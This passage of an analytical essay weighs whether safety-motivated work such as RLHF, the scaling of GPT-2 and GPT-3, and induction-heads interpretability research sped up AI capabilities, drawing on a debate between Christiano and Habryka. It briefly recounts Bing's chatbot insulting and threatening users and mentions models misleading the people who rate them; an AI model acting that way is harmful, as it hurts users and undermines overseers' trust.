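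Computing power was not a serious obstacle to either method. Supervised training used about 0.1% as much as GPT-3's original training, and RLHF used about 1.6%.

A substitute from outside OpenAI also existed by 2021. Google's FLAN fine-tuned a language model on public datasets, with the tasks rephrased as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the same data and found that it did slightly worse than their supervised baseline, and that contractors preferred the RLHF model to it 78% of the time. They thought this was partly because such datasets consist largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

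However, supervised training could do better than the paper's baseline. OpenAI later published a record of how it had trained the models it sold. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that text-davinci-002 was trained on answers people had written and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The record lists text-davinci-001 as supervised too. Only text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, used RLHF with a reward model. So for most of 2022, the instruction-following models OpenAI listed for its customers were supervised, although OpenAI had discussed RLHF in its January announcement.

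The post corrected an earlier analysis that had attributed some of text-davinci-002's odd behaviour to RLHF. So even people who studied these models closely could mistake a supervised model for an RLHF one. This suggests that the two kinds of model differed modestly in ordinary use, though these people had no RLHF model from the same series for comparison.

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two models directly. The results were mixed:

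- With four worked examples in the prompt, the supervised model classified 91.6% of 250 restaurant and business reviews correctly, and the RLHF model 87.2%.
- With no examples, the RLHF model was more than 30% more accurate than the supervised one.
- The RLHF model could write rhyming verse on request, which the supervised model mostly failed to do.
- The RLHF model's summaries were about 65% longer. When asked for one sentence, it used 42 words on average, compared with 23.

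Scale AI supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had a commercial interest in a good result. The comparison also doesn't isolate the training method, because OpenAI said its models might differ in their training data too. Still, the improvement on prompts without examples matters for a chatbot, since people rarely include worked examples in their questions.

How good the substitute looks also depends on what we remove from history. OpenAI already used human ratings of the model's own outputs to train text-davinci-002. If we remove only the reinforcement learning, OpenAI still has that method. If we remove all its safety-motivated work on human feedback, it may be left with only demonstrations written by people, which did considerably worse in the InstructGPT tests.

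*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes another possible substitute. People write comments on a model's answer, the model produces several revisions, and a scoring function picks the one that best follows the comments. Developers then fine-tune a model on the best revisions. In a test of removing offensive words from sentences, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the next largest only 8.7%, so the method needed a model that few labs had. The paper also appeared a month after the InstructGPT paper and cites it, so it can't show what people would have done if OpenAI had never worked on RLHF.

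### Chatbots trained without RLHF

Average quality may be the wrong test if RLHF's main advantage is avoiding bad answers. Habryka thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was their tendency to say controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control over this.

Google's LaMDA is the best example of a capable chatbot without RLHF. Google fine-tuned it on conversations that people had labelled, then had it generate several replies, discard any that seemed unsafe and choose the best of the rest. In June 2022 a Google engineer became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, so it could hold a conversation. But Google gave the public only very limited access to it. That fits Habryka's view that supervised training was not good enough for a release, but it could also reflect a large company's caution about any chatbot.

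Two of LaMDA's developers left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Users could talk to fictional characters for free, and many liked them. A participant in the exchange between Christiano and Habryka thought the company relied mostly on prompts and on fine-tuning with role-play dialogue, but said it might also have used RLHF. If the guess about fine-tuning is right, a chatbot trained with supervised fine-tuning could attract users. Character.AI didn't start a boom, but it was a small start-up that offered entertainment, and people probably forgave a fictional character for saying false or strange things.

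Meta's BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022, was a closer test. It was free and had a chat window, and its largest version was built on OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3. It soon repeated conspiracy theories and insulted Meta's chief executive, and interest faded. Christiano would answer that its underlying model was much weaker than GPT-3.5. He considered weak models the main problem with earlier chatbots.

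The argument then moved to the chatbot that Microsoft began testing in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened several users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had not trained it with RLHF. Habryka concluded that, if Branwen was right, using RLHF instead of supervised training could turn a product that could not make money into one that could. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the chatbot.

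This is weak evidence because nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. One participant pointed out that it often repeated itself, which neither text-davinci-002 nor LaMDA did, and suspected that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Gwern noted that Bing also searched the web, so users could influence it by putting text online for it to find. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, so the underlying model was different too. Microsoft kept the product available and quickly limited the length of conversations, which reduced the bad behaviour but did not establish its cause.

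These cases suggest that a supervised ChatGPT would have been a riskier product and that OpenAI might have released it later or restricted it more, but they don't show that it would have failed.

### Method, model, interface and price

Habryka began by saying that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. That was wrong, because several things had changed.

| Release | Base model | Further training | Access |
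|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | GPT-3 | None | Paid, for developers |
| text-davinci-001, early 2022 | GPT-3 | Supervised | Paid, for developers |
| text-davinci-002, March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised | Paid, for developers |
| text-davinci-003, 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF | Paid, for developers |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF, with dialogue data | Free chat window |

The stronger base model was not enough to start the boom, since developers had already used text-davinci-002 for eight months before the boom began. Nobody can say whether RLHF alone would have been enough, because text-davinci-003 was on sale for only two days before ChatGPT appeared. The table has no example of a GPT-3.5 model trained only with supervised fine-tuning and offered in a free chat window, which would settle the dispute.

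Christiano thought such a product would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it before people realised how much language models had improved. Members of the ChatGPT team were puzzled by its popularity, because most of the technology was not new. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

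The chat window can't be the whole explanation either. One participant had already tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 and was unimpressed, but found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. Another noticed that ChatGPT stayed coherent for longer, and suspected that the cause was a larger memory for earlier parts of the conversation, not RLHF. The dialogue data may also explain part of the difference. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022), and a ChatGPT trained only with supervised learning would have learned from those conversations too.

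The launch post also credits RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful outputs. This supports the idea that RLHF made OpenAI more willing to offer free access. If so, the method and the price were not independent causes.

It is unclear which model OpenAI started from. AIwire (2022) reported that ChatGPT was based on text-davinci-003, while a user who inspected the traffic between his browser and OpenAI found the name "text-davinci-002-render". OpenAI said only that it had started from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. If so, the base model was ready for most of a year before ChatGPT, and OpenAI could have released a supervised chatbot built on it much earlier. Perhaps it didn't because it thought supervised training was too risky, or just because nobody there expected a free chatbot to matter so much.

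### Christiano's and Habryka's figures

Christiano called his estimate of his own effect a wild guess. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

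Habryka estimated the effect of ChatGPT in dollars. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, that it varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on how well products did. He attributed $10 billion of that, or 8–20%, to ChatGPT, and thought even 40% would not be crazy. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. After seeing the estimate of 100 million users, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

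Habryka's $10 billion refers to extra investment across the whole industry, much of it probably inside Google. It is not the same as OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which MIT Technology Review also put at $10 billion.

Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but accepted it once he saw how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. On that definition, ChatGPT had raised the total by 2–5%. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Allowing for everything else, he estimated that the ChatGPT release brought it forward by one to four weeks.

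Habryka estimated closer to 8–16 weeks. He thought the new money would accelerate general AI perhaps three to five times as much as other AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards that goal. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

| Question | Christiano | Habryka | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do we remove? | His own work: a few days | ChatGPT: 8–16 weeks | One person's research or a whole product |
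| How much investment did ChatGPT add? | 2–5% | $10 billion of $200–500 billion | None, once they used the same definition |
| How useful was the new money? | No multiplier given | 3–5 times the usual | Whether it went towards general AI |
| What did the ChatGPT release change? | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks | The multiplier, and the chance of a much worse race |
| How much of that was due to RLHF? | Little | At least half | Whether a supervised chatbot would have done as well |
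| Would the boom have come anyway? | Yes, probably with GPT-4 at the latest | Not so soon | How quickly others would have built such a product |

The main disagreements are over which multiplier to use for ChatGPT and what would have substituted for RLHF. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by Habryka's multiplier of three to five gives 3–10 weeks, which closes much of the gap between Christiano's figure and 8–16 weeks.

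Christiano also called replaceability "a huge correction term", and thought it more reasonable to ask how much money had moved earlier, and by how long. He said people would have discovered how good language models were when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT.

Habryka argued that the boom was not inevitable because a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without anyone else making such a product. The gap was actually two and a half years, which strengthens his point. But the GPT-3.5 models did not exist for most of that time, and few labs had anything comparable, as the slow replication of GPT-3 showed.

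### Evidence since 2023

Zhou, Liu and colleagues soon produced better evidence about the substitute in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned one of Meta's language models on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no human ratings and no reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases. Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well therefore looks stronger for ordinary questions than it did in the InstructGPT tests. But Meta's model had learned from much more text than GPT-3 had, and by 2023 ChatGPT had already shown what a good assistant's answer looked like. The result also doesn't cover the embarrassing answers that worried Habryka.

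Researchers then found simpler ways to learn from preferences. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes three that need no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, from 2023, trains the language model directly to favour the answers people preferred. Identity policy optimization also uses pairs of answers but drops one of the assumptions behind the reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable.

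These methods show that the reinforcement learning part of RLHF was replaceable, at least once people understood it. They are poor evidence about how soon anyone would have started training on human preferences, because they built on RLHF.

RLHF may also have had a larger effect than either man allowed for in 2023, because later reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning. The algorithm DeepSeek used for R1 is a variant of the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and labs that had set up RLHF already had software and staff for training large language models with reinforcement learning. But OpenAI had developed the original algorithm for general reinforcement learning, not for safety, and had many specialists who would eventually have tried it on language models.

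In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Patel (2024) asked John Schulman, whose safety motives Christiano and Habryka had argued about, when OpenAI realised a chatbot would be useful. Schulman began his answer with the instruction-following models OpenAI already had. His answer confirms that ChatGPT grew out of the work on InstructGPT, but not that it needed RLHF.

According to the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book on OpenAI, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues after GPT-3 to pool their computing power to train one giant model. Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Hao also reports that Meta's leaders turned down researchers who asked for resources, and that Chinese investors became enthusiastic about funding very large models only after ChatGPT. She concludes that no other company or investor was willing to put unlimited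 sums into scaling before ChatGPT.

Hao's account makes it harder to believe that the money would have come within a few weeks anyway. GPT-3 had impressed researchers for more than two years, but it took a popular product to persuade the people who controlled the largest budgets. Her evidence raises the estimate for ChatGPT, but not RLHF's share of it.

Even Remmelt Ellen, who blames OpenAI's early safety researchers for speeding up AI by years, argued in 2025 that any company in OpenAI's position would probably have fine-tuned its models for many of the same safety features, because customers and regulators would have demanded it. His main complaint is about the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

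### Combining the steps

This estimate compares what happened with a world that lacks the safety-motivated work on RLHF but has everything else, including GPT-3.5, supervised fine-tuning and OpenAI's wish for a product. OpenAI, already the leader in language models, gained first. Other developers could follow quickly because OpenAI had published the method in several papers.

The direct technical shift was probably close to zero. RLHF made models more helpful, but Ouyang and colleagues found that it lowered their scores on several standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing in some of the original training reversed most of the loss. RLHF therefore did little for the underlying capabilities that matter most for risk, as Christiano also argued.

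To estimate the remaining effect, attention, we can apply the earlier formula for money that arrives early. We assume that research again supplies 41% of growth and that spending is 2–5% higher than it would have been. The next table gives the results for ordinary AI spending and for money four times as useful, the middle of Habryka's range.

| Spending stays higher for | Ordinary money | Money four times as useful |
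|---|---|---|
| 15 weeks, until GPT-4 | 1–2 days | 3–9 days |
| One year | 3–7 days | 12–30 days |
| Three years | 9–22 days | 5–13 weeks |

The one-year figure for ordinary money matches Christiano's guess of less than a week. The extra spending has to last for years to reach the top of his range or most of Habryka's. That is possible if ChatGPT permanently changed how much companies were willing to spend. But spending that lasts this long is hard to reconcile with the view that GPT-4 would have had the same effect 15 weeks later, although Christiano's figure also includes effects other than money.

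A year seems a reasonable upper limit for a central estimate. GPT-4 would have impressed people, but without ChatGPT's example OpenAI might have sold it only to developers. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 but chose not to release it, and began releasing it only when the gap between Claude and other public chatbots had narrowed. So the two labs with the best RLHF chatbots might both have waited. This gives a range of 1 to 30 days for the ChatGPT release.

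Only part of this effect can be credited to RLHF. The InstructGPT results, the experience with BlenderBot 3 and OpenAI's own account of harmful outputs all suggest some chance that a ChatGPT trained only with supervised learning would have flopped, or that OpenAI would have been afraid to release it. LIMA and the long commercial life of text-davinci-002 suggest that this chance was below one half. If it was one in four, RLHF's expected effect through ChatGPT is between about five hours and a week. If it was one half, as Habryka estimates, the upper end is about two weeks. His own figures imply at least 4–8 weeks.

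At the illustrative rate of 1 to 5 percentage points a year, Habryka's 4–8 weeks would add 0.08 to 0.8 points of risk. Anyone who accepts the overhang argument would lower this estimate.

The link to reasoning models could change the result more than any of this. Suppose that experience with RLHF brought reasoning training forward by one month, and that such training doubled the speed of progress, as in the earlier example. Every later capability would then arrive two weeks early, equal to the highest of these estimates for ChatGPT. A one in ten chance that this happened would add about a day and a half to the estimate. There is little public evidence either way.

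An estimate in weeks also leaves out which companies are competing to develop AI. Apart from speed, Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had brought in Microsoft and Google. He considered both less careful than the leading labs and thought their involvement would make AI harder to regulate. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome regulation that burdens their smaller competitors. Either could be right about the effect of the boom, but RLHF's share of that effect again depends on whether a chatbot trained only with supervised learning would have caused the same boom.

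New disclosures could reduce some of these uncertainties. Microsoft could publish how it trained Bing's chatbot, OpenAI could say whether it considered releasing a supervised chatbot, and former staff could describe how much of the reasoning work reused RLHF software. But nobody can now measure how the public would have received a supervised ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers could train one today on the old base model and test how often it gives offensive answers, but the testers would already know what a chatbot can do, and no company would be deciding for the first time how much to spend on chatbots.

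## Other cases where the credit is disputed

People who blame safety researchers for speeding up AI usually point to more than RLHF. RLHF required a capable language model, and some of the people who wanted to try it also helped build that model.

### Scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2018 Alec Radford of OpenAI trained GPT-1, which drew little attention. Dario Amodei, who then oversaw safety research at the company, wanted to use human feedback on more than simulated robots. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he needed a language model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". His team joined Radford's effort and trained a series of larger models, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

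According to Hao's 2025 book, Amodei then argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, to lengthen its lead. Microsoft was about to deliver 10,000 of the most powerful chips available, at a time when a few dozen counted as a lot, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model. Some colleagues doubted it would work, and others preferred to scale gradually. The result was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI began selling access to it in June 2020, about eight months after training probably finished, so any extra time for safety work was short.

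This was capability work with a safety rationale, not safety research. In Christiano's simple model, *B* (the speed-up as a fraction of what direct capabilities work would achieve) is close to 1 for a team trying to train the largest language model in the world. The team also made unusual use of the someone-else argument. According to Remmelt Ellen, the team expected another company to scale up soon if it didn't, and treated this as a reason to go first. Going first for that reason makes sense only if OpenAI would have used the lead better than its rivals.

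Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by "at least a few years", and he thinks Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. His best evidence is Hao's finding that other companies did not fund scaling without reservation until ChatGPT. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion without explaining what the technology would look like and be good for. Hao concludes that OpenAI was unusual in its billionaire backers, its ideology and Sam Altman's talent for raising money. The Intercept (2026), introducing an interview with Hao, also dates the sharp acceleration of the AI race to ChatGPT's launch.

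Ellen adds that GPT-2 may have helped OpenAI get the money for GPT-3. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI until researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Ellen argues that without that money, OpenAI might have run out of computing power.

The opposing view is that scaling was likely whatever OpenAI did, because Google had published the transformer in 2017, chips were getting cheaper and the web supplied the text. The same year, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported that errors fell predictably as training data grew, in language modelling and several other tasks. Google announced Meena, the chatbot that led to LaMDA, in January 2020, and by February, a year after GPT-2, Microsoft had its own model with 17 billion parameters. Google may not have been spending "unqualified"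 sums by April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, but it was spending enough to train PaLM, announced that month, with about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3.

Much of this evidence comes from companies that had already seen OpenAI's results. PaLM followed GPT-3, and Microsoft's model followed GPT-2. DeepMind's early interest is even weaker evidence, because Geoffrey Irving had brought a memo with him from OpenAI arguing for scaling language models. The Baidu study and the transformer are better evidence, but they show only that others had the ingredients.

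The likely delay to GPT-3 depends on what we imagine removing from its history. If we remove only Amodei and his safety colleagues, OpenAI still has Radford and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who was also keen to scale up transformers. The largest published models of this kind grew about elevenfold in the year after GPT-2. At that pace, OpenAI would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, about eight months later than it did, or later than that if Microsoft had not invested.

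Without OpenAI, a model of GPT-3's size would have arrived 25 months later, according to Cottier's extrapolation of average growth. A popular chatbot might have taken longer, given Google's caution with LaMDA, although Character.AI opened to the public two months before ChatGPT. One to three years seems a reasonable range for the chatbot's delay. Ellen's guess is therefore possible but high, and it applies to the whole company, not just its safety researchers.

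Later capabilities would have been delayed less than the product. Suppose the boom in spending had started two years late, while chips still became 1.4x cheaper each year and methods 3x more efficient. Effective compute would have grown 4.2x a year during the delay instead of 15x. After two years, developers would have been about 11 months behind, and late investors could have made up some of that time by hurrying. This is the overhang argument again, which people at OpenAI used at the time to justify scaling early. But demand affects chip production, and Ellen points out that Altman later sought money for new chip factories, which would add to the hardware he had warned about.

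### Induction heads and H3

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is much more clearly safety research than training GPT-3 was, but knowing how a model works may also help people build a better one. The example critics cite most often began with a paper on induction heads that Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2022. An induction head is a part of a transformer that continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Lake Geneva" and the model reads "Lake" again, the head finds the earlier "Lake" and makes "Geneva" more likely. Olsson and colleagues argued that such heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from the text in its prompt.

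*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., December 2022) described H3, a design meant to replace most of the attention in a transformer. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead carry a summary forward from token to token, and the computation they need grows almost in proportion to length. However, they had performed worse than attention on language, and the team wanted to know why.

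It tried them on two toy tasks. In the induction task, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". Existing state space models did badly on at least one of the tasks, so the team designed a layer to do what they couldn't:

output = *Q* × Diag(Shift(*K*) × *V*)

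Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are three versions of the input, and × multiplies them entry by entry. Shift stores the last few tokens, and Diag keeps a record of the whole text. When the model reads "2", Shift still holds "a", so the inner multiplication adds "2" to the record. When "a" appears again at the end, the outer multiplication retrieves "2" from the record.

The table gives the results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The toy tasks used two-layer models, and the perplexity tests used models with about 125 million parameters.

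| Type of layer | Induction task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (ordinary transformer) | 100 | 100 | 20.6 | – |

H3 clearly drew on the work on induction heads. In *H3*, a blog post about the project, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) described the toy tasks as "inspired by recent explorations into the mechanistic basis behind in-context learning". But the paper credits associative recall to a 2016 study by Ba, Hinton and others, and says that linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute, loosely inspired the layer. Interpretability therefore influenced the team's choice of tests more than the design.

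The last column is even better evidence of how replaceable the insight was. With two attention layers added, H3 beat the transformer by 1.0 points and Gated State Spaces beat it by 0.8, although Gated State Spaces had failed the toy tasks. The team's larger models, which had up to 2.7 billion parameters, all included two attention layers, so the improvement from the toy tasks may have been small in the models that mattered most. This is one comparison at one model size, and the difference could be larger elsewhere.

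Without Anthropic's paper, the team would still have had the same problem, and a suitable test had already existed for six years. The work would probably have taken a few months longer, but there might have been no delay.

H3's successors have advanced further than many people expected. The paper introducing Hyena, a design from early 2023, also credited research on how transformers work. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, describes H3 as the first to close most of the gap with attention. It identifies time invariance as the main remaining limit, meaning that the layer updates its summary by the same rule whatever it reads. Mamba, released in December 2023, removed that limit, and its developers used a version of the induction task to explain why this was needed. One alignment researcher called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability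 has concrete effects on capabilities, but doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit.

AI21 Labs, Nvidia and IBM have released open-weight models that combine Mamba layers with attention. None of them leads the frontier, and the leading companies publish little about their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether they use anything similar. Even if they do, a delay of a few months without Anthropic's paper would have ended long before anyone built a large model this way, so the paper didn't directly bring any date forward. If the whole line of research now supplies 2% of growth in effective compute and is three months ahead because of the paper, the lasting shift is about two days.

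### Keeping interpretability findings private

A more recent case shows that findings about a model's internals can reach a leading developer. In 2023, researchers from MIT, Meta and elsewhere noticed that language models direct a surprising amount of attention to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens mean little. They called these tokens attention sinks and found that keeping them in memory let models handle much longer texts. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it compared part of their attention mechanism to attention sinks. The researchers were trying to make models more efficient, so this is not a spillover from safety research. But it suggests that people with commercial motives will find the easier-to-find facts about model internals whether or not safety researchers publish them.

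That may not hold for deeper findings. Nate Soares of MIRI guesses that interpretability is not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and he wants the field to grow. But he expects that if it succeeds well enough to matter for safety, its researchers will come across serious capability improvements first, and will have to start working in private before then. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, he says he would prefer a large community whose members share findings freely with each other, keep them from everyone else and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thinks it is much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

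Hobbhahn and Chan found very few capability gains that depended on interpreting particular networks. They warn that this may only show how far interpretability lags behind the best models, since tools that are more useful for safety will probably also be more useful for capabilities. They recommend showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They also expect a few decisions to cause most of the harm, so a researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

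The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives more weight to the harm that secrecy does. He thinks the field needs many more people, including academics, and that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse it. One commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone then had good tools for looking inside their models.

The time it takes others to rediscover a finding supports Soares's view of deep findings and Nanda's view of ordinary ones. Few people try to understand networks completely, so when someone makes a real breakthrough, no one else might be close to finding it. The earlier calculation gave a median lag of three years when two teams were searching and each had a 1% chance of success per month. H3 is therefore a poor guide to the harm such a breakthrough could do.

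### A world without a safety community

Some critics blame the AI safety community as a whole for bringing capabilities forward, arguing that fear of careless developers helped create three of the leading AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind under Google's ownership. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they distrusted Altman.

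The events are well documented, but developments that didn't depend on the safety community also drove the field. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, came from a university group in Toronto. The transformer came from Google researchers working on translation, and the chips came from the computer game market.

One essayist has imagined a history in which DeepMind and OpenAI never exist and cloud companies sell language models as dull office infrastructure. Hardly anyone tries to scale the models up until the mid-2020s. By then chips are plentiful and a model of GPT-4's size costs a few million dollars, so progress is sudden and nobody has prepared for it. By 2027, AI in this history has mostly caught up with forecasts made in the real world. The author admits that the story is not evidence, but it is a useful reminder that a slower start does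 not necessarily make AI development safer.

The effect of a single paper is easier to estimate than that of a whole community, because the estimator can change one decision on one day and leave everything else as it was. Removing a community means changing what thousands of people believed over two decades, then guessing what careers they would have had instead. Amodei might have become a physicist or led a less cautious scaling project at Google. Few independent rivals are available for comparison, since the safety community influenced several of the leading labs. Removing the community would also remove RLHF, tests for dangerous capabilities and most of the people now calling for restraint, so it is unclear even whether the community has sped up or slowed down AI capabilities overall.

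Examining one link at a time is more manageable. Suppose, for illustration, that DeepMind had a 30% chance of failing without Yudkowsky's introduction, that without DeepMind there was a 50% chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI, and that without OpenAI the boom would have started two years later. The introduction brought the boom forward by an expected 3.6 months (0.3 × 0.5 × 24). If both probabilities are half as large, the estimate falls to 0.9 months. People who know which other investors DeepMind was talking to could narrow the first probability, but nobody has comparable evidence about the community as a whole.

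### Signs of a sound attribution

Citations are the easiest evidence to find, but researchers cite work for many reasons, including courtesy, so it helps to check where a citation appears. Fu and colleagues cite the induction-heads paper when they choose their tests and linear attention when they design the layer. Citations like these are better evidence of influence than a long list of references in an introduction.

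Testimony is stronger when it comes from the person who used the idea and predates any argument about blame. AutoGPT's creator credited ARC's safety test on the day he announced his program, when he had little reason to exaggerate or hide the connection. Accounts of GPT-3 from Amodei or his critics need more checking because both have a stake in the answer.

Timing can rule out a link more easily than it can prove one. H3 appeared nine months after the induction-heads paper, which is long enough for the paper to have influenced it. But members of the group behind H3 had been publishing on state space models since 2020, so the paper can't have started their research. A visible change of plan, as when Google's leaders declared a "code red" after ChatGPT, is better evidence of influence than plausible timing.

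Even when citation, testimony and timing all agree, they show only that one piece of work influenced another. Showing that the influence made a lasting difference also requires evidence that no good substitute was on its way. There is strong evidence that ARC's test inspired AutoGPT, but a substitute, BabyAGI, appeared within weeks. The best evidence is a direct comparison like the one with Gated State Spaces, where the same team trained the substitute under the same conditions. Nobody can run that experiment for GPT-3. The strongest evidence that GPT-3 was hard to replace is that Google had the transformer, the chips and the text for nearly three years without publishing anything comparable. That evidence would weaken if former Google staff revealed that the company had planned such a model before May 2020.

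## Applying the same discount to the benefits of safety research

Evidence that others would soon have produced a substitute should lower the estimate of the good a piece of safety research did, as well as the harm. If others would soon have developed RLHF, models would soon have followed instructions anyway, and safety researchers would soon have had the same method to study. On this reasoning, both the benefits and the harms of RLHF would soon have come about without the original work, so that work was roughly neutral.

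Habryka recalled that before ChatGPT, people had told him their work on RLHF mattered because it might well not happen without them. Anyone who said that can't consistently call RLHF inevitable when discussing its harms. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to come sooner or later.

### The same discount on both sides

Let *G* be the good a method would do, and *R* the risk it would add, if nobody else ever found it. Let *p* and *q* be the fractions of *G* and *R* that remain after we allow for others finding it later. The net effect is *pG* − *qR*. If *p* and *q* are equal, this is *p*(*G* − *R*), so the discount shrinks the net effect but cannot make good work harmful or harmful work good. It makes the work neutral only if *p* is zero, meaning that others were ready to find the method at the same moment.

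Christiano's view that timing and form matter amounts to claiming that *p* is well above zero. He argued that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, need the same ingredients as RLHF. RLHF also makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models that mislead the people who rate them.

But the benefit of an early start depends on how people use the extra time. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but later judged that he was off by a factor of about 100. Researchers who had RLHF early therefore spent part of the extra time waiting for larger models, which made *p* smaller than he had hoped.

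### Why the two discounts can differ

Far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so a safety result may take longer for someone else to find. In the earlier model of rediscovery, going from six searching teams to two could roughly double the median time until another team finds the result. If six companies are looking for a method's commercial use and two safety teams are looking for its safety use, the safety benefit of finding it early lasts about twice as long as the harm from earlier commercial use.

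This helps less when both uses come from the same method. A company that rediscovered RLHF to sell a chatbot would also have made its models follow instructions, but it would have had less reason to publish the method or study how it fails. One participant in an online discussion raised the idea, without endorsing it, that safety researchers should leave RLHF to companies, which need it for their products, and work on problems it won't solve. Another replied that safety researchers might try versions that companies wouldn't. Redwood Research, a non-profit safety organisation, had tried to push its reward model's error rate extremely low. That is a good defence of Redwood's project, but a weaker defence of work on ordinary RLHF.

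Some safety work may also have to be done in sequence. In a toy model by Nate Soares, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Many people working in parallel can do 900 of them. The other 100 consist of four pieces of work that each take 25 years, however many people join in. If the dangerous system is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work, because the remaining 24 years are too short for the 25-year pieces.

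The sudden failure in this model depends on knowing both dates exactly. If the dangerous system is equally likely to arrive at any time in a 20-year period, bringing it forward by a week has about a 0.1% chance of cutting off the last piece of work. This equals 5 percentage points for each year the system is brought forward, the top of the illustrative range used earlier.

Christiano disagreed that safety work is unusually sequential, and said Soares had offered no evidence. A reader pointed out that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. Adding people to capability research has similar limits. Epoch AI notes that two teams who write the same paper achieve little more than one, so extra researchers help only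 if they can divide the work into different useful tasks.

### The ratio of safety to capability researchers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made an argument for publishing. Suppose there are ten times as many capability researchers as safety researchers, and both groups are equally good. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities would advance less than 10% faster. Now suppose they instead stopped publishing, and this slowed safety research by 50%. Accidental spillovers from safety research should speed up capabilities less than everyone switching would, so it is hard to see how general secrecy could be worthwhile.

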